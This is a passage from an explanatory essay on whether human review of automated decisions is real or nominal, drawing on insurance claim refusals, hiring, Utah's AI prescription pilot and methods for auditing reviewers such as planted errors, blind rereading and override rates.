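Suppose Ana's insurer has a doctor look at every refusal. Power means that the doctor can restore her seven days and that the insurer then pays for them. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores whatever the reviewer does. An insurer could create one by accident, for instance by sending each override to a manager who routinely reverses it. The doctor's decision should therefore take effect without anyone else's approval, and it should not count against the doctor later.

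*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on people overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how overseers felt, not how many errors they caught, but a doctor who feels that way has little reason to read the file closely.

A reviewer needs to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Besides the predicted stay of 14 days, the doctor needs Ana's clinical notes, the clinic's telephone number, time to use both, and some idea of which patients the tool predicts badly. According to Sterz and colleagues, training that exposes people to a system's actual errors can help them recognise such errors later. The physicians in Pakistan had taken only a general course on AI.

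People have self-control, in this sense, if they can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom reduce it. If overseeing a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues regard the oversight as ineffective, however capable the person is. Telling the doctor to concentrate would not help much with the two hundredth file of the day, but shorter sessions and more varied work might.

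Fitting intentions are the easiest condition for a company to damage. If the insurer pays its doctors for each file they close, they can earn money fastest by agreeing with the software. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of a system's outputs. A target for overrides would be no better, because doctors would meet it by reversing correct refusals and approvals. The insurer could instead set no target for agreeing or disagreeing with the software, and judge doctors on cases where someone has established the right answer.

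A reviewer's other duties can also conflict with the review. Marta has to fill a vacancy with the best person she can find and also notice if the ranking is unfair. Sterz and colleagues describe almost the same conflict, in which a manager who can correct unfairness only by inviting apparently weaker candidates may not want to. Marta's employer could ask a colleague with no stake in the vacancy to check the list for fairness.

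### What the job is like

Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into questions that an employer can ask about a particular workplace. They treat monitoring as a search for signals, which can fail in three ways. If Ana's file doesn't include her fourth-floor flat, the information is unavailable. If a nurse mentioned it on page 40 of a scanned document, the doctor may not notice it. The doctor might also notice it but wrongly assume that Ana has a daughter at home to help. The insurer would need to ask the clinic for more information in the first case, redesign the screen in the second and improve its guidance in the third. Giving the doctor more information would solve only the first problem and could make the nurse's note harder to find.

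They also ask whether an intervention is feasible, which is separate from whether the reviewer is allowed to make it. A doctor may have full authority to restore the seven days, but if the clinic has already given Ana's bed to someone else, the decision comes too late.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Nobody has yet shown that companies that use the template make fewer wrong decisions.

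Faas and colleagues studied the question from the overseer's side. Their workshop participants found that they couldn't usefully check all 82 test answers, and described approaches they preferred. Some looked for points the AI had awarded unjustly, using what they had learned about its weaknesses. Others concentrated on borderline cases, or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Only the last approach is worrying, because the enjoyable tests aren't necessarily the ones most likely to contain errors.

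The participants wanted to understand their role clearly, get some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers and with the AI itself. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery, agency and relationships with others, and makes tolerable demands. Their account differs from that of Sterz and colleagues mainly in emphasis. The four conditions include motivation as something a reviewer must have, while the workshops treated it as something the job sustains or wears away. Conscientious doctors whose only task at an insurer is to click "approve" will probably not stay conscientious for long. The workshops produced paper designs for better screens but did not measure whether such screens help people catch errors.

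### Judging the case before seeing the output

A score influences how a reviewer reads the rest of the case. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend will tend to notice the facts that fit it, an effect known as anchoring. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score.

The evidence for this is encouraging but modest. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for some time before deciding seems to partly counter anchoring, although people then like the system less. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered alone first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that conflicted with the system's. Everett and colleagues found that physicians improved whether they saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

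Even if writing down an answer first doesn't change the doctor's final decision, it also gives the insurer a record of the software's influence. A doctor might, for example, write "21 days" and then change it to 14 after seeing the prediction. But the doctor must work through each case from the beginning, so the insurer saves little time. The method makes most sense for serious decisions and for a sample of the rest.

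### Uncertainty and explanations

A system can show a confidence score with each output, so that reviewers know which outputs to check most closely. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits as inconsistent, although the accuracy ratings shown beside ChatGPT-5.1's advice did improve physicians' scores.

Confidence scores help only if they are accurate. When a tool reports 90 per cent confidence, it should be right about 90 per cent of the time, for 71-year-olds as well as for patients in general. Even an accurate score can mislead in a single case. The tool reported high confidence about Ana, so a doctor who used the score to decide where to spend time would have spent very little on her.

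Explanations are riskier because they may make a wrong output more convincing. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up 17 correct answers, 15 of them in cases where they thought a quoted passage supported the system's output. Gaube and colleagues also conclude, from a wider body of research, that explanations don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

An insurer could respond by giving reviewers statements about the patient that they can check. A doctor who reads "The tool assumed that the patient can climb stairs" can compare that with Ana's notes or ask the clinic. The doctor can't check "Patients with this profile usually go home after 14 days" against Ana's case in the same way, even though it sounds like a reason.

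### Reasons for agreeing

In many offices, a reviewer can accept the software's output with one click but must write a report to override it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who know an override will require a report may accept outputs they doubt. If an insurer gives its doctors six minutes for each case and the report takes five, a doctor who overrides the software has only one minute left to review the case.

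It could drop the report, but then nobody would learn why doctors depart from the software, and careless overrides would become easier. Asking for a short reason whether doctors follow the software or override it removes the imbalance and keeps the record. Having to justify a decision may also make people more attentive, although Sterz and colleagues note that it can also increase their stress. They present these effects as plausible and cite no trial of equal reporting duties.

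Doctors will soon start pasting "agree with recommendation" into the box. A question about the case is harder to answer without thinking. Whatever the doctor decides, the form could ask which fact in the notes most strongly favours a longer stay. Someone who had not opened Ana's file would have to invent an answer.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

People can review only the cases where the software is unsure. One technique, conformal prediction, has the system produce a set of possible answers instead of one. The designers choose a probability, such as 95 per cent, and the method guarantees that the sets will contain the right answer at least that often. The system acts on its own when a set contains a single answer, and a person chooses when it contains several.

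Suppose the insurer's tool sorts stays into 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. For one patient it returns only "14", and the claim goes through. For another it returns "14 or 21", and a doctor picks between them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which, for certain tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the options the system returned. This restriction prevents some bad overrides, but it also prevents the doctor from choosing 28 days when that is the right answer.

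The guarantee holds on average over many cases like those used to set the system up. It doesn't apply to any individual patient, and the errors could be concentrated among people who are unusual in ways the data doesn't record. If the set had contained only "14", Ana would have been sent home with no doctor involved. Routing therefore works best when patients, clinics or staff can also refer a case for review that the software has classed as easy.

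### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers catch more errors than one only if the company chooses the right rule for combining their decisions. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, each reviewer corrects 40 per cent of wrong outputs and overrides 3 per cent of correct ones. We assume for now that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
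|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 320 | 561 | 741 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 80 | 9 | 429 |

Letting either reviewer override a decision corrects the most errors but gives the worst total. Requiring both to agree gives the best total but leaves 420 of the original 500 errors. An insurer that cared mainly about wrongful refusals might still let either reviewer override. A company could also have a third person settle disagreements, which costs more but avoids choosing between these two rules.

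Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases, because difficult cases mislead most people. A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision has another reason to agree with it, so the two should work separately. The company should also state which reviewer is responsible for each part of the check, or it may recreate the gap that Gaube and colleagues found in the hiring case.

### Fifty thousand decisions a month

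All these remedies take time. Suppose a company makes 50,000 decisions a month and gives a reviewer six minutes for each, or 5,000 hours in total. If a full-time employee has about 125 hours a month for reviewing after meetings, training and leave, the company needs 40 reviewers. If it reviews only the 10 per cent of cases that its software flags, it needs 500 hours and four reviewers.

The cheaper plan leaves every error in the other 45,000 cases uncorrected, but it doesn't necessarily leave more errors overall. Suppose 5 per cent of all outputs are wrong, and the flagged cases contain 60 per cent of the errors. The reviewers again correct 40 per cent of wrong outputs and override 3 per cent of correct ones.

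| Cases reviewed | Reviewer-hours | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| All 50,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,425 | 2,925 |
| The 5,000 flagged | 500 | 600 | 105 | 2,005 |

Here four reviewers do better than forty because 30 per cent of the flagged outputs they check are wrong. But if the flags were no better than chance, the four reviewers would fix 100 errors and create about 140. At these rates, flagged review reduces errors only if more than about 7 per cent of the flagged outputs are wrong.

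The company could use some of the 4,500 hours it saved to review the flagged cases properly. At 12 minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours, and reviewers would have time for a telephone call in some cases. The company should also spend 100 hours reading 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases. About 22 of these would contain errors. Without such a sample, the company would not know that its flags were missing 1,000 errors a month, including Ana's.

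Workload limits preserve the time available for each case when the volume rises. If a software update raised the share of flagged cases from 10 to 15 per cent, the same four people would have 7,500 cases and four minutes for each. Without a limit, they would handle the extra cases by reading less. Time pressure worsened the pathology experts' errors when they followed wrong advice, but none of this research gives a safe number of cases per hour. A company can still set the time per case in advance and decide what happens to cases that don't fit, for example by continuing a patient's care until someone has read the file.

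### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A company can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach on new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 5 October 2026) reports that the state has approved an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatment.

A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may choose only from low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. Under rules the state calls "hard stops", it must turn away or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

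*Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) describes a program in which physicians' involvement decreases over three stages. The description comes from the company's own announcement.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | Four weeks |
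| Two | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Three | Later patients | A physician checks 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect | None stated |

The state's description closely matches this. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In every account, physicians move from approving prescriptions to checking them after patients may have started treatment.

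To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 per cent agreement between the system and physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If it misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage. After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, it must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Patients can reach a physician through the app at any time without paying more.

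Outside approval matters because Nolla has a strong financial reason to see its own results as good enough. If two physicians each spent six minutes on a prescription and their time cost $150 an hour, the review would cost $30, six times the monthly price. Nolla could afford that for 100 patients but presumably not permanently. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company some reason to be careful, because it bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs.

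### What should permit each loosening

Before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the state should know how often the system would have been wrong without them. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's statement that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations, but agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy because a physician who sees a recommendation first may be influenced by it. The figure would be much stronger evidence if both physicians recorded their own choice of treatment before seeing the system's. According to the public descriptions, the two work independently, but this may just mean that they don't see each other's answers.

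A 95 per cent threshold also treats all disagreements alike. The patient loses little if a physician would have chosen a different cream of similar strength, but if the system prescribed something unsafe to a pregnant woman, one case in a hundred would be far too many. Utah already has a better model in its pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company graded the AI's disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, and those in its early reports ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

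The number of patients limits what the first stage can establish. If physicians agreed with the system in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 89 and 98 per cent. If none of the 100 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 100, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. With 500 patients and no serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take around 3,000 patients. An absence of harm in the first stage is even weaker evidence that the system is safe on its own, because two physicians were there to prevent harm.

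Hard stops raise a similar problem. Perhaps only two or three of the first 100 patients will be pregnant, so a perfect record on the pregnancy rule might reflect only two or three tests. The state wants a clean record "across hundreds of cases", but even hundreds of cases could include few that test a given rule. Simulated patients who should trigger each rule would provide better evidence, and Utah has independent firms stress-test the system's safeguards.

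The second stage is the most informative part of the design because the system acts alone while a physician still looks at every case, so the state can count the errors that reach patients. Doctronic's plan has no such stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the company moving from full review to checking 10 per cent of cases. Nolla should have to show that disagreements stay as rare and as mild as before, and should follow patients long enough to learn whether their skin improved or reacted badly. Eight weeks may be long enough for the earliest patients, but not for someone who joined in the seventh week.

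Evidence about one kind of case shouldn't justify less review of another. Utah originally allowed Doctronic to leave full review after 250 prescriptions in total, a condition a company could have met almost entirely with routine blood-pressure drugs. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. A similar rule for Nolla would mean counting results separately by treatment, and perhaps by skin tone because the system judges photographs.

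Some critics object to the whole approach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged that 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. They strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous", which accurately describes Nolla's third stage. The strength of this objection depends on the harm a missed error would do. For acne cream that harm is usually small and reversible, so the objection is much stronger against renewing heart medication on the same terms.

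The third stage has a weakness that the state could fix. Suppose the system issues 600 prescriptions a month and six are wrong. A 10 per cent sample of 60 prescriptions would miss all six errors slightly more than half the time. With 6,000 prescriptions and the same error rate, a 10 per cent sample would almost certainly include several errors. While the service is small, requiring a minimum number of cases would therefore protect patients better than requiring a percentage.

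Utah requires every prescription to go out under the licence of a physician, who is formally responsible as the prescriber. In the third stage, that physician will not have seen most of the prescriptions, and so will lack the knowledge and opportunity to stop a particular mistake. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the physician can be responsible for the treatment rules and for how well the sampling works, but hardly for an individual patient's prescription. A patient who reads the physician's name on the label could easily believe that the physician is responsible for that prescription too.

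## How to tell a real review from a nominal one

A physician's name on a prescription doesn't show whether the physician read the patient's answers, and a doctor's signature on Ana's refusal doesn't show whether the doctor opened her file. Her insurer, or an auditor with access to its records, could find out. Some measures, such as the time spent on each case, need only the logs that claims software usually keeps. More informative measures require someone to establish the right answer in a sample of cases.

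Academic research is of limited help in choosing among them. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Some of the best data from real work comes from airport security and US health insurance.

### Time per case

A very short decision time can rule out a real review. If Ana's file runs to 40 pages, nobody read it in ten seconds. Patients suing the insurer Cigna make this argument, alleging that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. An average can still mislead, because a doctor might read files in the morning and sign them all at noon, or spend 20 seconds on most cases and 15 minutes on a few. An auditor should therefore ask for the time spent on every case and for an account of what the reviewer did before signing.

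A long review time proves much less than a short one, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. Logs of which pages the doctor opened and whether anyone phoned the clinic are better evidence of work, but they don't show whether the doctor thought about the case.

Insurers' published response times measure how long a request takes to be answered, not how long a clinician spends reviewing it. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard request in 2025. That day includes time in a queue, and the median covers approvals that software may have issued immediately, so a clinician could have spent an hour on each refusal or no time at all.

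### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Companies often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the share of wrong outputs, *h* the share of those that reviewers correct and *f* the share of correct outputs they wrongly override, it equals

*e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different combinations of the three can give the same total. Suppose two insurers each make 10,000 decisions a month.

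| | Accurate software, attentive reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 20 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Errors after review | 30 | 910 |

Override rates don't distinguish these insurers, although one leaves thirty times as many errors as the other. Checking whether the overrides were justified would make the inattentive reviewers look better than the attentive ones. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which describes arrangements like the one in the right-hand column as "fictional human oversight", includes override quality among the things to measure, but here 91 per cent of the inattentive reviewers' overrides were right, against 82 per cent of the attentive reviewers'. People who intervene only when an error is glaring will seldom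 be wrong when they do, and their failures are among the cases where they agreed with the automated decision.

Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If a software update doubles the number of wrong outputs and the override rate stays at 1.1 per cent, the reviewers probably aren't noticing errors. Attentive reviewers should also override more often when the software reports low confidence, provided its confidence scores track its accuracy.

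### Differences between reviewers

If a company assigns cases at random, its reviewers should override the system at similar rates. If each reviews 1,000 cases and the true rate is 3 per cent, most should fall between about 2 and 4 per cent. A doctor at 0.2 per cent and a colleague at 9 per cent can't both be applying the same standard, so patients' results depend on which doctor reviews their case. The gap doesn't show which doctor is closer to the right answer. Similar rates don't prove much either, because reviewers who approve every case will also have the same rate.

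Differences in refusal rates are harder to interpret when cases are not randomly assigned. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. The share of requests refused in June 2024 ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent across insurers. Differences between patients could explain part of such a range, and the inspector general recommended that the federal Medicare agency find out the reasons. A company can avoid this difficulty by giving several reviewers the same 50 files and comparing their answers.

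### Planting errors

When reviewers rarely reject a system's outputs, a company can insert outputs it knows to be wrong to check whether the system is accurate or the reviewers are inattentive. Airports have tested security screeners this way for years. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener spots them. The screener learns immediately that the item was a test.

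An insurer could do the same with old claims for which it has established the right decision. It would attach a wrong recommendation to each claim, put it in a doctor's queue and block any letter to the patient. In the example of the two insurers, the attentive reviewers would catch about 90 of 100 planted errors and the inattentive ones about 10. Allowing for chance, the attentive team's true catch rate would probably lie between 83 and 94 per cent and the inattentive team's between 6 and 17 per cent, so 100 planted errors are enough to tell the two teams apart.

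It is harder to judge whether review does any good, because reviewers can introduce errors as well as fix them. Suppose reviewers at the earlier insurer, whose software gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, catch 40 of 100 planted errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well, is about 31 to 50 per cent, so the reviewers fix somewhere between 155 and 250 of the 500 real errors. Planted errors don't show how often reviewers override correct decisions, but the insurer can have someone recheck the month's 485 overrides. If 285 of those were wrong, the reviewers created more errors than they fixed, even if they fixed 250.

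That conclusion depends on the planted errors being about as hard to notice as the real ones, and the airport data gives reason to doubt this. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had inspected over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests, but they caught 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones. A reviewer's score on planted errors is therefore probably an upper estimate of the share of real errors they catch.

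One cause is that planted items can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 such images. They judged that 34 per cent of the airport's planted images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 per cent of items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 per cent of items projected onto bags. An insurer that wrote its test claims carelessly would have the same problem. It would do better to reuse its own past mistakes, with the identifying details changed.

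Repeating the same test is another problem. The screeners' average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images. As more of them approached a perfect score, the test became worse at distinguishing good screeners from weaker ones.

Planting errors also changes the work it measures. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, and airports plant images partly to counter this. If an insurer's software is wrong once in 100 cases and the insurer plants another error in every 100, its doctors encounter errors twice as often and may look harder. That is a good reason to keep planting errors, but the doctors' catch rate may fall once the insurer stops.

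The fact that made it wrong to refuse Ana was missing from her file, so a doctor could have discovered it only by asking. An ordinary planted error would not test whether doctors ask. The insurer could test this by arranging for a clinic to answer questions about a missing fact, and counting how many doctors call.

### Rereading the cases where the reviewer agreed

A company can look for real errors by taking a random sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software and having another qualified person decide each one without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. Each of the two insurers in the table had 9,890 such agreements in a month, of which 10 were wrong at the careful insurer and 900 at the careless one. A sample of 300 would probably contain no errors at the careful insurer and about 27 at the careless one.

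Unlike planting errors, this method can find kinds of mistake that nobody anticipated. But it costs more per case, and the second reader can be wrong. If two competent doctors disagree about one file in twenty, a sample of 300 will produce about 15 disagreements even at an excellent insurer. Someone has to settle them before the company counts them as errors.

The best published example is an outside review, HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The inspector general took a random sample of 250 refusals to approve care in advance, issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. Experts in coverage rules checked the files, and physicians read the medical records when medical need was in question. An estimated 13 per cent of the refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage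 rules.

The physicians knew that an insurer had refused every request, which might have made them either suspicious or deferential. The procedure also slightly favoured the insurers, because a physician who agreed with a refusal could settle the question alone, while one who thought the care was necessary needed a panel of three to agree. The Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, objected that the study covered "only a narrow sample" of patients, Healthcare Dive reported. The sample was small, and a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But it was random, and the 15 insurers covered nearly 80 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, so the objection does little to weaken the result.

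A second sample in the same report covered refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. About 18 per cent of these should have been approvals. Most of the errors came from staff, who for example overlooked a document in the file, or from badly programmed systems. At one insurer, a programming fault stopped the software from sending certain claims to a person, and the insurer thought it might have affected 163 other claims. A test of the insurer's reviewers would have missed the fault, because the claims never reached them.

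### What appeals leave out

Appeals are the easiest measure for outsiders to see, but also the easiest to misread. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of those, according to *KFF* (2025), a news item from the American Hospital Association. Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed about 9.6 per cent of all refusals on appeal.

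The newest full counts are for 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million refusals, an appeal rate of 11.5 per cent and a reversal rate of 80.7 per cent among those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed 9.3 per cent of all refusals, or about 380,000. They upheld roughly 90,000 on appeal, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

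People who appeal may have stronger cases, more energetic doctors or more to lose than people who don't, so the four-in-five success rate among appeals may not hold for all refusals. Appeal statistics alone show only that the share of refusals that were wrong lies between about 9 per cent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and 98 per cent, if all of those were wrong.

Even the 9 per cent is an uncertain count of mistakes. Insurers may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document. They also have a reason to reverse doubtful refusals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. The figures also combine refusals that software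 recommended with refusals made without it.

The inspector general's 2026 data on care after a hospital stay show how misleading the reversal rate can be on its own. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Type of facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
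| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals against refusals of nursing care succeeded at more than twice the rate of appeals against refusals of rehabilitation, the kind of care Ana needed. The gap is much smaller when reversals are counted as a share of all refusals. The 95 per cent success rate for nursing care appeals is still alarming, because it means that a second review almost always overturned the first. At naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of the nursing-facility requests, the rate was 97 per cent. HHS OIG was right that this raises concerns about the refusals nobody appealed, but it can't say how many of those were wrong.

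A random sample of refusals can show how many wrongful ones a review fails to correct. In the inspector general's 2019 sample, 13 per cent of refused requests should have been approved, but insurers reversed only about 3 per cent of the refusals, according to Advisory Board (2022). At least ten of every thirteen wrongful refusals therefore stood.

Nobody can repeat this calculation for 2025 from the data insurers must publish, because federal rules require them to post the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals. KFF's August analysis put the percentage at 67 for the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The drop from 81 per cent may not be an improvement, because the new figure covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests. A rule the government proposed this year would add the missing counts. A bill in Congress would also make Medicare Advantage plans report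 how many requests they refused with the help of technology such as AI, which would connect the appeals to the use of such software.

### What the ICO found among employers

There are no comparable appeal statistics for Marta's applicants. The closest evidence comes from the UK regulator, the ICO, which talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

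Most of the employers believed otherwise, and told the regulator that their managers looked at applicants' scores on a screen and chose by hand who went forward. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, managers often did this only for applicants with good scores. In its case study, software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

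Marta's employer can easily test whether she is really reviewing applications by counting how many she opened in each band of scores. If she read 19 of the top 20 and 3 of the other 180, her average time per application might look respectable even though almost nobody she rejected received a review.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. Employers with something to hide were presumably less likely to volunteer, so practice elsewhere could be worse. According to DIGIT, the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations likely to be automating decisions about candidates, and they agreed to act on its recommendations.

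The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what its new guidance would cost and achieve, found inconsistent human involvement more widely. It cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and only 2 per cent reported no oversight at all. Those figures offer little reassurance, because the recruiters would have given much the same answers. The ICO also notes that only 1 per cent of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, and infers that genuine automation is uncommon because many systems keep people involved. The recruitment findings weaken that inference, because employers who wrongly believe that their managers decide won't report automation.

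### What public agencies publish

British central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. By November 2025 the register of these tools listed more than 100, including some that give risk scores to claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A claimant can learn from the register that a tool exists, but a description of the tool doesn't establish how often officials disagree with it or whether they are right to. A department would have to publish results from tests like those above to show that.

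An audit can establish that an insurer broke the rules without measuring how often. The federal Medicare agency audits insurers every year and judges whether a sample of refusals was appropriate, but as of the inspector general's 2022 report, it did not calculate an error rate.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, asks agencies to record who justifies an assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It points out that the same body may do both, in which case outsiders have good reason to ask for the underlying results. The paper also stresses that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as the misrouted insurance claims show.

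### Records that would convince an outsider

Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it had no examples or figures to show what its reviewers did. A company that wanted to prove its review to a court, a regulator or a sceptical customer would need roughly these records:

- for every case, the software's output and version, whether a person reviewed it, and which rule sent it to that person or let it through;
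- what the reviewer could see, what the reviewer opened, and when;
- the decision, a short reason, and whether the decision actually took effect;
- any help the reviewer had from another AI system;
- the results of planted errors and blind rereading, including bad results, and what the company changed afterwards.

The entry on AI help comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI companies' own research but applies well here. A doctor who checks a refusal by reading an AI summary of the file may never see what the summary left out. The paper also proposes recording how severe each defect was and how long it took to discover, which for an insurer is how long a patient went without care.

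*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* adds near misses and an analysis of whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. An insurer could check this by tracing 50 overrides to their final outcomes. If the reviewing doctors restored care in all 50 but the insurer paid in only 31, the doctors have less power than the insurer's policy claims.

Companies will object to the cost of these checks. In the example of 10,000 decisions a month, ordinary review takes 1,000 hours at six minutes a case. Reviewing 100 planted errors adds 10 hours, and rechecking 485 overrides and rereading 300 agreements adds another 157 at 12 minutes each. Preparing the test cases and settling disagreements would take more time. Doing all this every month would add at least a sixth to a company's review costs, which is a lot. Doing it once a year would add between 1 and 2 per cent, which seems a modest expense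 for finding out whether ordinary review does any good.

Reviewers can reasonably object that logging every page and pause is close surveillance, and that a manager could use the logs to punish slow readers, who may be the careful ones. Individual scores are also unreliable when each reviewer sees only a few planted errors. If ten doctors share 100 planted errors, each sees ten, and one who catches four could have a true catch rate anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent. At the airport, even a rough ranking required roughly 100 planted images per screener, and the minimum reliability recommended for decisions about individuals required between 159 and 324, depending on the half-year. A company should therefore report results for whole teams, replace names with codes when it shows case records to outsiders, and be slow to discipline anyone over a few misses.

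Both reviewers and managers can also game the measures. Reviewers who know the company times them can wait before clicking, and colleagues can warn each other about test cases. Keeping the time thresholds secret and replacing test cases often would help. Managers can plant errors that anyone would catch, or reread only the files of their best doctor. The remedy is to have an outsider write the test cases and draw the sample from the complete log, including the cases no person saw.

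## When a contract says that people decide

Ana's insurer says in a brochure that medical professionals review its decisions. Some American insurers make similar statements in the documents that define a member's cover, where they may be terms of a contract. A patient can then argue that the insurer broke its promise by letting software decide, even if the refusal was medically correct. Federal judges have let patients pursue this argument against UnitedHealth and, in a slightly different legal form, against Cigna. Neither case has reached trial.

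### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

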